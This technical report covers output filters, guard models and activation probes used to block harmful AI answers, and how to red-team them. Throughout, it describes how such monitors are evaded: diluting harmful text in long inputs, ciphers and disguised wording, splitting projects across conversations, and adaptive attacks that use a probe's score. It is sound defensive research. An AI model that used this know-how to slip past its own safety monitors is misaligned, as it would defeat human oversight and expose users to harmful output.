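A service can't reliably detect a harmful project split across several turns by adding up a separate score for each turn. Suppose a harmful project takes five turns that score 0.2 each, while a security student asks 20 harmless questions that score 0.05 each. Both conversations add up to 1.0. To tell them apart, the filter has to process the turns together and identify their purpose, so it should receive the same earlier turns as the generator, including any summary of them. If the user starts a new conversation, the filter loses that history, and only account-level monitoring can connect the parts.

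### Why guard models miss more in long text

A similar dilution happens inside guard models that are themselves language models, although they don't explicitly average token scores. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured it in 15 guard configurations, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. They took short texts labelled safe or unsafe from public test sets and surrounded them with Wikipedia passages, up to a total of 32,000 words.

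On average, the guards caught 76% of unsafe texts at about 250 words and 25% at 32,000 words. The share of safe texts they passed changed by about one percentage point. As the text got longer, the guards mostly shifted toward labeling everything safe.

The researchers tested whether length alone was responsible by filling the same space with copies of the unsafe text instead of Wikipedia passages. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, so length reduced detection somewhat, but diluting the unsafe text with Wikipedia passages reduced it much more.

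A guard of this kind reaches its verdict at the last token of its input, and it uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from the earlier tokens. The attention weights add up to one, so more filler leaves less attention for the harmful passage. In six guards that Chen and colleagues examined, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words. The margin by which the guards scored "unsafe" above "safe" also shrank.

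The researchers checked this explanation by hiding parts of long texts from the guards. The guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe texts when given the full text, 70.2% when given only the harmful passage, and 24.0% when given only the same amount of random filler. So the improvement came from isolating the harmful passage, not just from shortening the text.

Guard models vary widely in how much their detection declines on longer inputs. WildGuard went from catching 86% of unsafe texts to almost none, partly because many of its outputs on the longest inputs contained no readable verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is built to monitor answers during generation, fell from 85% to 18% on a stricter setting. A buyer should ask for a guard's miss rate at several lengths, including the longest the product allows.

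### Repairing a guard without retraining it

Chen and colleagues tested two repairs. The first splits the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if any chunk looks unsafe. The second finds the small set of attention heads in the guard that focus most on harmful passages and sharpens them, so that the tokens with the highest attention scores receive a larger share of the attention. Any service can split text into chunks, but sharpening requires access to the guard's internals.

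The best settings depend on length, so they come from a lookup table based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. The guard first reads the whole text normally, and the repair runs only if the verdict is "safe". The results below are averages for six guards. The two sets of long answers are the most similar to what an output filter checks.

| Measure | No repair | Chunks | Sharpened attention |
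|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main test: F1 score | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Main test: safe texts flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Long answers, first set: F1 score | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long answers, first set: safe texts flagged | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| Long answers, second set: F1 score | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Long answers, second set: safe texts flagged | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Relative text processed at 32,000 words | 1.00 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

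Chunking improved detection more, but taking the maximum over chunks also produced more false positives on longer texts. With a fixed chunk size of 64 words, the false positive rate rose from 21.8% with four chunks to 75.5% with 512 chunks. With 512-word chunks, it rose from 14.2% to 34.9% over the same range of text lengths. Larger chunks give the filter fewer chances to make a mistake, but each chunk can contain more filler.

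Many of the safe texts came from test sets that include deliberately difficult harmless cases, so these false positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, but they are still too high to ignore. A service could reduce false alarms by sending only the flagged chunks, with some surrounding text, to a stronger filter. The stronger filter would then not have to run on the entire text.

Repairs also help only filters that handle long text poorly. PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust to long text, gained nothing on average from chunking. The chunks in this study also don't overlap, so a harmful passage can still be split between two of them.

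The researchers built the original texts by inserting a harmful passage into encyclopedia text, which they picked either at random or for its similarity to the passage. Detection also fell as texts got longer when the filler was real conversation, program code or Chinese text, and both repairs helped in those cases too. None of these tests covers harm that appears only when the reader connects several distant passages.

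### Training a guard on long text

The software company ServiceNow took a more direct approach with AprielGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data include sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues tested it on 282 long documents and conversations, such as incident reports, with harmful material inserted at different depths. More than half of these texts were between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens long.

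On long texts, AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful cases and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it flagged almost no harmless cases but caught only 78% of the harmful ones. Reasoning may still help a filter decode a disguised answer.

These results are much better than those in the LongGuard study, but the two tests used different material, and the ServiceNow team reported no other guard's results on its long documents. The team did compare guards on records of agents at work. AprielGuard, without reasoning, caught 77% of harmful cases and flagged 2% of harmless ones. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, with reasoning, caught 46% and also flagged 2% of harmless cases. Llama Guard 4 caught 21% and flagged 32%. AprielGuard's training included agent records, which may explain part of its lead. Training on long text looks promising, but these tests don't separate its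 effect from that of training on similar material.

### How often to check a stream

Frequent checks on a streamed answer can require much more computation. Consider an answer of 600 tokens with 30 sentences of equal length. If the filter starts again from the beginning at each check, it reads this many tokens:

| Check | Number of checks | Tokens read without a cache |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the end | 1 | 600 |
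| After each sentence | 30 | 9,300 |
| After each token | 600 | 180,300 |

A filter that caches its earlier work reads each token only once, so it reads 600 tokens under all three schedules. This makes frequent checks practical for filters that cache, but not for an ordinary LLM judge that starts over at each check.

Checking more often doesn't guarantee an earlier block. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3Guard, one made for complete answers and one made to monitor tokens. On unsafe answers from WildGuardTest, a public test set, the complete-answer version caught 64.1% by the end of the first sentence, while the token version caught only 33.8%. The token version also had a lower false positive rate (4.0% against 7.9%), so part of the difference may come from a higher threshold for flagging. The sentence-based SentGuard caught 83.5% with a false positive rate of 4.5%.

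Part of the difficulty comes from training. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that classifiers trained on complete answers lose accuracy on partial ones. Copying a whole answer's label to each of its tokens doesn't solve this. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this marks the harmless opening of a harmful answer as unsafe, which teaches the filter to block harmless openings.

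Li and colleagues instead built a training set of 29,000 prompts and answers with more detailed labels. These labels are expensive, so Wei and colleagues start with the label for the whole answer and gradually shift the training target toward the point where the model's own risk scores rise. If those scores rise in the wrong place, the new targets can contain the same error.

*FreoStream* (2026) notes that even a perfectly trained streaming filter can't check text the generator hasn't written yet. Some openings could lead to either a safety lecture or harmful instructions, so a service has to wait for more text to tell which one is coming.

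### What the user has already seen

If a service shows text immediately, the amount that gets out depends on the time between checks and the speed of the filter. Suppose the service checks every $k$ tokens, the generator writes $r$ tokens per second, and the filter takes $d$ seconds. If harmful text can start anywhere and the filter recognizes it at the next check, the user sees on average about

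$$\frac{k}{2} + rd$$

harmful tokens before the block. With a check every 100 tokens, 50 tokens per second and a half-second delay, that is 75 tokens. Checking every 20 tokens reduces it to 35. Most of the remaining exposure then comes from the filter's own delay, so checking still more often would help less than using a faster filter.

A buffer like SentGuard's removes both sources of exposure. But it releases everything the filter approves, even if later text shows that the approval was a mistake. On WildGuardTest, Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard first flagged unsafe answers at sentence 2.58 on average, compared with sentence 8.22 for GPT-5.5, used as a judge without special training. Even with a buffer, the user would already have about one and a half sentences with SentGuard and seven with GPT-5.5. Some of those sentences may be harmless, so a buyer should ask how much harmful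 text gets out as well as when the first flag comes.

Removing an answer from the screen may come too late, because the user may have copied it and a program connected to the service will already have received it. Where a few sentences could do serious harm, the service should hold the whole answer until the filter has finished checking it. At 50 tokens per second, a 600-token answer would take 12 seconds to appear. That is too long to wait in every chat, but the service could hold only the answers that the filter gives an above-normal early score, and stream the rest as usual.

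## Using the model's internal activity as a second signal

A text filter has to infer what an answer means from the text, even when it reads the whole conversation. The generator has usually computed that meaning already, and some of it can be detected in the model's activations. These are the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that each layer of the model produces for each token. They encode what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. An activation probe takes these numbers as input and returns a score for harm.

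A probe takes very little extra compute, because the generator computes its activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Does disguised text leave a trace?

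When an attacker gets the generator to replace dangerous words with harmless ones, the generator presumably has to track what the harmless words stand for to write a correct answer. Its activations should then contain a trace of the real subject, which a probe might detect. To evade both the output filter and the probe, the attacker would have to disguise the text and also change the generator's internal activity, without spoiling the answer.

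This is a hypothesis, and even if the trace exists, a probe trained on plain text might not recognize it. The hypothesis also explains why a probe can miss a harmful project split across separate conversations, since the generator may never infer the project's purpose.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) tested a version of the hypothesis on copies of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to read and write ciphers. A probe that read the activations at the last token of each prompt caught every harmful prompt in four ciphers from its training data, and between 96.8% and 99.5% in three ciphers it had not been trained on. OpenAI's moderation service, which reads the text, caught at most 0.2%. A Claude model prompted to watch for ciphers caught every harmful prompt in five of the seven ciphers, and 80.7% and 45.8% in the other two, which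 hid the message inside ordinary-looking text.

These results are less conclusive than they look because the test included no harmless prompts in cipher, so a probe that had only learned to flag enciphered text would have scored just as well. Training on plain text alone gave poor results on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers improved them sharply, but this could happen whether the probe had learned to detect harm or just cipher. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that probes for truth and deception have picked up features that only tend to accompany them. Its remedy is to train on matched negatives, harmless examples that otherwise resemble the harmful ones. For a cipher probe, these would be harmless requests in the same ciphers.

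*Trojan-Speak* (2026) provides more direct support. Its probes did no better than chance on encoded text that the model couldn't decode, but detected harmful content almost perfectly once the model could decode it.

The hypothesis therefore looks sound for encodings that the generator can read. There is less evidence that it holds for substitute words whose meanings appear only in the prompt, which none of Youstra and colleagues' ciphers used.

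### How Anthropic trained its probe

Anthropic's probe, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, gives each token a linear score:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, joined end to end. Training sets $W$, a list of weights of the same length, and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability of harm, so a score of zero means 50%. By token $t$ the generator has processed the prompt and everything it has generated so far, so $\psi_t$ can reflect the context that an exchange classifier has to process separately.

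A single token can score high by accident. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of the latest $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If one token scores +20 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −0.625, so the spike alone doesn't make the text look harmful. Sixteen tokens that each score +3 average +3. Much longer windows made the probe worse.

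Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but one later turns harmful. If every token gets the label of its exchange, the probe is trained to score that opening both high and low. With equal numbers of each kind of exchange, the probe does best by assigning a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, though nothing harmful has happened yet.

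Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a weighted loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/c}}{\sum_{u=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_u/c}}.$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the exchange, and $y$ is its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The penalty $\ell$ at position $t$ is $-\ln \sigma(\bar z_t)$ for a harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-\sigma(\bar z_t))$ for a harmless one. The weight $w_t$ is larger where the probe's score is higher. The weights add up to 1, and $u$ indexes the positions. The constant $c$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores.

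Consider an exchange with only three scored positions:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaged score | −4 | −3 | +3 |
| Weight | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| Penalty if the exchange is harmful | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Penalty if the exchange is harmless | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the exchange turns harmful at the third position, the probe's scores are right, and the weighted loss is only 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be 2.37, nearly all of it from the two low scores on the harmless opening. If the whole exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.04 under equal weights. This heavy penalty suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm cuts off the answer. Low scores throughout a harmful exchange still produce a high loss, because the weights add up to one.

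In use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average:

$$m_t = a z_t + (1-a)\,m_{t-1}.$$

The new average $m_t$ is a weighted average of the latest score and the previous average, where $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest score. With $a = 0.1$, a previous average of −2 and a new score of +6, the result is −1.2. The service has to store only this average between tokens, instead of a window of past scores.

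The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. With each filter set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. Removing the averaging or the weighted loss made the probe worse, as did reading fewer layers. The weighted loss also beat the running maximum that Anthropic had used to train its 2025 classifiers. Training with a running maximum can be hard because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning.

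The probe's one clear disadvantage was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, none adapted to the probe. Anthropic had called for adaptive testing in 2025, after experiments with reusing a model's own computation.

Storing activations can be a bigger obstacle to building a probe than training on them. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage. They could then train several versions of the probe on the same activations at once.

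### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of filters by averaging their scores. Pairing a probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped much less and took more compute. They chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

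The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes from the text classifiers. When the researchers compared how the filters ranked the attacks by apparent harm, the two text classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. All three were trained on similar data, but the text classifiers work out the meaning from the words, while the probe uses what the generator has already computed.

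A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each filter's score is the right score plus a random error of typical size $s$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. The typical error of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

If two filters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the filters reduces the error by only about 3%, compared with about 19% at a correlation of 0.3. An attacker can also target whatever the two filters have in common, so even a small difference between them may be valuable.

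### The deployed cascade

Anthropic built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the probe reads every exchange as the generator writes. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the service sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose a disguised answer scores +4 on the probe and −1.5 on the classifier. The final score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1.5 = 1.525. With a blocking threshold of 1, the service would stop the answer, although the classifier alone would have passed it. If the probe's score were +1 and the classifier's −3, the final score would be −0.8, and the service would not interrupt the answer.

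Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a trial from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a service with ten million exchanges a day would run about 550,000 second checks and block about 5,000 exchanges.

The cascade used about a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's single exchange classifier, and about an eighth of that of the earlier cascade. The earlier cascade's first stage was a small language model, which used 77% of its compute. Replacing that model with a probe removes nearly all of this, and the rest of the eightfold reduction comes from sending 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage instead of 10%. The fortyfold reduction also includes a roughly threefold saving from newer models and more efficient software, so a company that only adds a probe to an existing classifier should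 expect a smaller reduction. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a public summary of the work, reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude.

As in any cascade, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. The attacker can therefore succeed either by keeping the probe's score below the first threshold or by lowering the combined score. Anthropic can make the first approach harder by setting that first threshold low, since a false alarm from the probe uses some compute but doesn't block anyone.

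In Google DeepMind's design, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model decides the cases in between. A confident false alarm from the probe therefore stands, whereas Anthropic's classifier can overrule one. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

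Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's cascade and made about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours of work, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that got the model to answer most of the eight target questions in enough detail. No method got it to answer all eight.

This is the lowest rate of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, but it rests on a single success, so the true rate could be anything from about one vulnerability per 36,000 attempts to one per eight million. The single exchange classifier's rate, one per 113,000, is well inside that range. Even the system with separate input and output classifiers would have produced only three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. The result is good evidence that Anthropic made its filter use much less compute without badly weakening it, but weak evidence that the filter became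 stronger.

### When the attack targets the probe

Google DeepMind researchers are less optimistic about determined attackers, writing that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The probe they chose for long inputs missed 2.41% of cyberattack requests disguised with existing jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74%. But when another model rewrote each request to hide it in an innocent-looking story, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. The rewriting model had one try per request and no feedback, although an earlier version with feedback was not significantly more successful.

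Attackers evade a detector more often when they can calculate its score. Alotaibi and Ahmed included a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B among their seven safeguards. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none of 300 that an automated search had adjusted to evade it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a similar drop for HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. An adaptive attack cut its detection rate to nearly zero on two older models, and got harmful answers past it in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

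*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that monitors the start of the answer, with mixed results. On a Llama model, it caught every attack of two adaptive kinds, but only 65% of attacks chosen to minimize the probe's score. On a Mistral model, a more specialized version caught no adaptive attacks. Both versions read only the first five tokens, which is too few for an output filter. When harmful answers began with a harmless passage longer than that, the Mistral probe missed them all, while the Llama probe stopped every answer, harmful or harmless.

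These failures don't contradict Anthropic's result. The attackers in each case worked with open models, so they could use the detector's score to guide their search. Anthropic's participants attacked through an API and couldn't see the score. Anthropic's probe also reads every layer and is backed by a text classifier. The studies don't show which difference matters most, but they give a service good reason to keep its probe and the probe's scores private.

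Using several probes might also help. Youstra and colleagues found about 100 independent directions in Llama's activations, each of which identified harmful prompts almost perfectly. An attack that hides harm from a probe on one direction may leave it visible in the others. The researchers didn't test this against adaptive attacks, and an attacker who could calculate all the probes' scores could try to lower them together.

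Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also show how a block rate can mislead a buyer. On Llama 2, their middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because Llama 2 would have refused nearly all the blocked prompts anyway. On Vicuna, a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary instructions flagged 26% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. A buyer should ask how many successful attacks a probe prevents and measure its false positives on the product's own traffic.

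### A detector that reads output probabilities

A company that builds on another company's API usually can't read the generator's activations, so it can't train a probe. Some APIs do reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detector called LADE that uses these probabilities.

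LADE looks at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The most likely token may be an ordinary word, but a harmful request also changes the probabilities of many less likely ones. LADE first finds the tokens whose probabilities change most:

$$\Delta(v) = |\mu_h(v) - \mu_b(v)|.$$

Here $\mu_h(v)$ is the average probability of token $v$ after harmful requests, and $\mu_b(v)$ is its average after harmless ones. LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest differences. For each new request $q$, it scales their probabilities to add up to one, which gives a list $x(q)$, and measures how far this list is from those of known harmful requests:

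$$d(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert x(q)-x_j\rVert.$$

The lists $x_1,\dots,x_K$ belong to the $K = 5$ nearest harmful requests, and the bars mean straight-line distance. LADE blocks the request if $d(q)$ is at or below a threshold. This check runs before the generator writes anything, so it can't replace an output filter.

On ten test sets, with Llama-3-8B as the generator, LADE classified an average of 96.9% of cases correctly, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard. It took 34 milliseconds per input, compared with WildGuard's 553. With only the 20 most likely tokens, it made the same decision as with the full list on 6,998 of 6,999 requests, so it needs very little access to the generator. But its errors vary by generator. It flagged 1% of one set of harmless requests with Llama-3-8B and 28% with Mistral-7B.

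Lee and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew every detail of LADE and adjusted 50 harmful prompts both to evade it and to push the generator toward a harmful answer. LADE caught 24 of the 50, after catching every prompt from the ordinary version of this attack. WildGuard, attacked with the same search budget, caught 11, and Llama Guard 4 caught none. The counts are small and don't show how many of the missed prompts produced harmful answers.

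The proposed explanation for LADE's lead resembles the argument for probes. An attacker can mislead a separate guard model without affecting the generator, but to evade LADE they have to change the generator's probabilities and still get it to answer. These two goals conflict, though not enough to stop half the attacks.

LADE also depends on the generator's safety training. On Gemma-7B, its accuracy was 68% before instruction and safety training and 94% afterward. A jailbreak that suppresses the effects of that training may therefore weaken LADE too. Even with LADE in place, one jailbreak method got harmful answers from the trained Gemma model on 41 of 50 prompts.

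LADE's operators can add examples of successful evasion to its reference set without retraining anything. For one jailbreak method, this raised detection from 42.0% to 93.5% and false positives from 2.2% to 5.4%. When the researchers adapted their attack to the expanded version, that version caught 48% of the prompts, while the original caught 24% in the same test.

A company that runs an open model itself can train a full probe instead. It has to recheck the probe whenever it changes the generator, because the same position in the activations can mean something different in another model. Youstra and colleagues' probe worked across several fine-tuned copies of one model, but they trained it on activations from many such copies.

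## Testing the model and its filters together

Testing each layer separately can't show how well the layers work together, so a defender has to attack the complete service. A poor choice of questions, threshold, attackers or scoring can make a weak filter look strong.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the forbidden questions before anyone attacks, so that the team can't later drop the ones that go badly. The answers should be harmful whatever reason the user gives, and the generator should be able to answer when nothing stops it. Otherwise the test may count ignorance as safety. For half of their question set, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had two outside experts check that each request was feasible and had little or no legitimate use.
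2. Collect harmless traffic and use it alone to set the threshold. This prevents a developer from improving the attack results simply by blocking more. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations before comparing them. The defender should then measure the false positive rate again on harmless traffic that played no part in setting the threshold. The sample has to be large. Ten flags in 10,000 conversations suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.
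3. Run the whole pipeline as customers will use it, with the same prompt templates, streaming, length limits and error handling. This catches faults between the components. Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier is perfect.
4. Let authorized testers adapt their attacks to the system. Without this step, a filter may look strong only because nobody has tried to beat it. Cunningham and colleagues got better submissions after they gave testers sample questions with the scoring criteria. The testers should normally see only what a customer would see. A second round, in which they learn which layer blocked them, would measure how much of the protection depends on hiding this, as in the staged attack in *STACK*.
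5. Score the text that the service released, including anything it streamed before a block. In a fixed test of their probe, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, and they note that this may underestimate the success rate. The defender should also save the generator's full answer and each filter's verdict, which show afterward which layer did the work.

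### Why fixed test sets mislead

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) reports tests of ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

One possible reason is that the developers trained Qwen3Guard on the public prompts or similar ones. But many of the new prompts also presented a request as routine business or research, which made them a different kind of test. Young wrote them, and the sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Some of the labels are also debatable. One published example is a general question about protecting against social engineering, which many services would be right to answer.

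The public set also included about 500 harmless prompts, while the guards should have refused nearly all the new prompts. This difference matters little for Qwen3Guard, which by Young's totals caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, but it explains most of Llama Guard 3's drop from 51.1% to 24.8%. The 8-billion-parameter version caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, and it scored higher on the public set mainly because it correctly allowed nearly all the harmless ones. The large drop is therefore well supported for the strongest guards but not for all ten.

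Young tested prompts, so the figures aren't miss rates for output filters. The study did find two faults that a test of the full pipeline should look for in any filter built on a language model. Two guards answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. A service needs a rule for filter output that contains no verdict, and the safe choice is to block. Some guards' accuracy also depended on the prompt template. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, so a score from one template may not apply to a product that uses another.

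### Keeping the output check inside the loop

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) compared a fixed test with an adaptive one on the same systems. It used two small open models and 300 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a public test set. The defense marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, the model rereads its answer in a new context without the user's message. If it judges the answer harmful, the service sends a refusal instead.

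In the fixed test, each system received one prepared prompt per task. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts and had up to ten attempts at each task. The output check ran on every attempt, so the attacking model received only what the service released. If the researchers had attacked the generator alone and applied the check afterward, each search would have stopped at the first harmful answer, even if the check would have caught it.

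| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The figures are attack success rates. The fixed test made every defense look much stronger than it was against repeated attempts. On Llama, the reminder and the marking had almost the same success rate in the fixed test, but in the adaptive test attacks succeeded almost twice as often against the marking as against the reminder.

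Most of the increase came from having more attempts, at least on Qwen. In a sample of 100 tasks, the fixed test had produced 11 successes. The attacking model beat the layered defense on 41 of those tasks when it was told only that each attempt had failed, and on 48 when it was shown the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that less informative refusals are unlikely to help much. This may be true for an attacker that mostly keeps trying. But the result is weak evidence about staged attacks, because the small attacking model in this test did not systematically try to work out which layer had stopped it.

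The researchers had saved the answers that the output check blocked, so they could measure its contribution. In the fixed test on Qwen, attacks would have succeeded 18.3% of the time with the two prompt defenses alone, and the output check cut this to 9.7%. But the researchers did not set the defenses to the same false positive rate. On harmless XSTest prompts with Qwen, the layered defense refused 19.6% and the marking alone refused 12.4%, so some of the layered defense's advantage may come from refusing more. The output check caused only 16 of the layered defense's 49 false refusals, which suggests that a developer could reduce false refusals while keeping the check.

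An earlier version of the system applied its defenses only to requests that a classifier rated as risky. The classifier rated 116 of the 300 harmful tasks as safe, and those tasks accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A test that used only flagged requests would have missed these attacks.

Replaying attacks that worked on one system is no substitute for searching for new attacks on another. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen worked when the researchers replayed them once against Llama with the same defense.

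### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers with enough time will often find a way through, so a defender also needs to know how much effort it took. Hours are an easy measure to understand, but experts get more done in an hour than beginners, and the totals are often estimates. For Anthropic's 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "3,000 hours" in the headline result is just below that range.

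A service can count queries exactly, but a tester may spend an afternoon writing one query or send thousands with a script. Cunningham and colleagues excluded testers whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since these people may have been using the free access for something else. They then divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries to account for differences in campaign size. This rate also depends on the campaign's rules. For the last two systems, Anthropic stopped deducting queries from testers' credits. Testers then had less reason to limit their queries, which could lower the rate even if the filter were no stronger.

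Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model by its cost in dollars. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of several leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal combination cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

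These prices apply only to random search. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The study also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, so finding no universal jailbreaks is evidence of resistance to common techniques but not to a determined attacker.

All these measures depend on what counts as a success. For Anthropic to class a vulnerability as high-risk, more than five of eight jailbroken answers must contain at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's. To measure detail, Anthropic has a model without safeguards answer each question, then turns the answers into a rubric listing the details a useful answer would contain. If that model's answer contains 12 of the listed details, a jailbroken answer needs at least six.

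Under this rule, six half-complete answers count as a high-risk vulnerability, but five complete ones don't. Half the details may also be useless if a crucial step is missing, or enough for someone who can find the rest elsewhere. Reporting results at several cutoffs would show whether a conclusion depends on the rule. In the 2025 prototype test, for instance, nobody got more than six of ten answers when each had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

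### How much Anthropic's counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues' counts of high-risk vulnerabilities are small, so chance could explain much of the difference between systems. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number $X$ follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The exact 95% interval for the expected number, when testers have found $k$, runs from $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ to $\lambda_{\text{high}}$, where

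$$P(X \ge k \mid \lambda_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid \lambda_{\text{high}}) = 0.025.$$

For the system with a probe, $k = 1$. The two conditions become

$$1 - e^{-\lambda_{\text{low}}} = 0.025, \qquad e^{-\lambda_{\text{high}}}(1 + \lambda_{\text{high}}) = 0.025,$$

which give 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives a range of about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million. The same calculation for all four systems gives:

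| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

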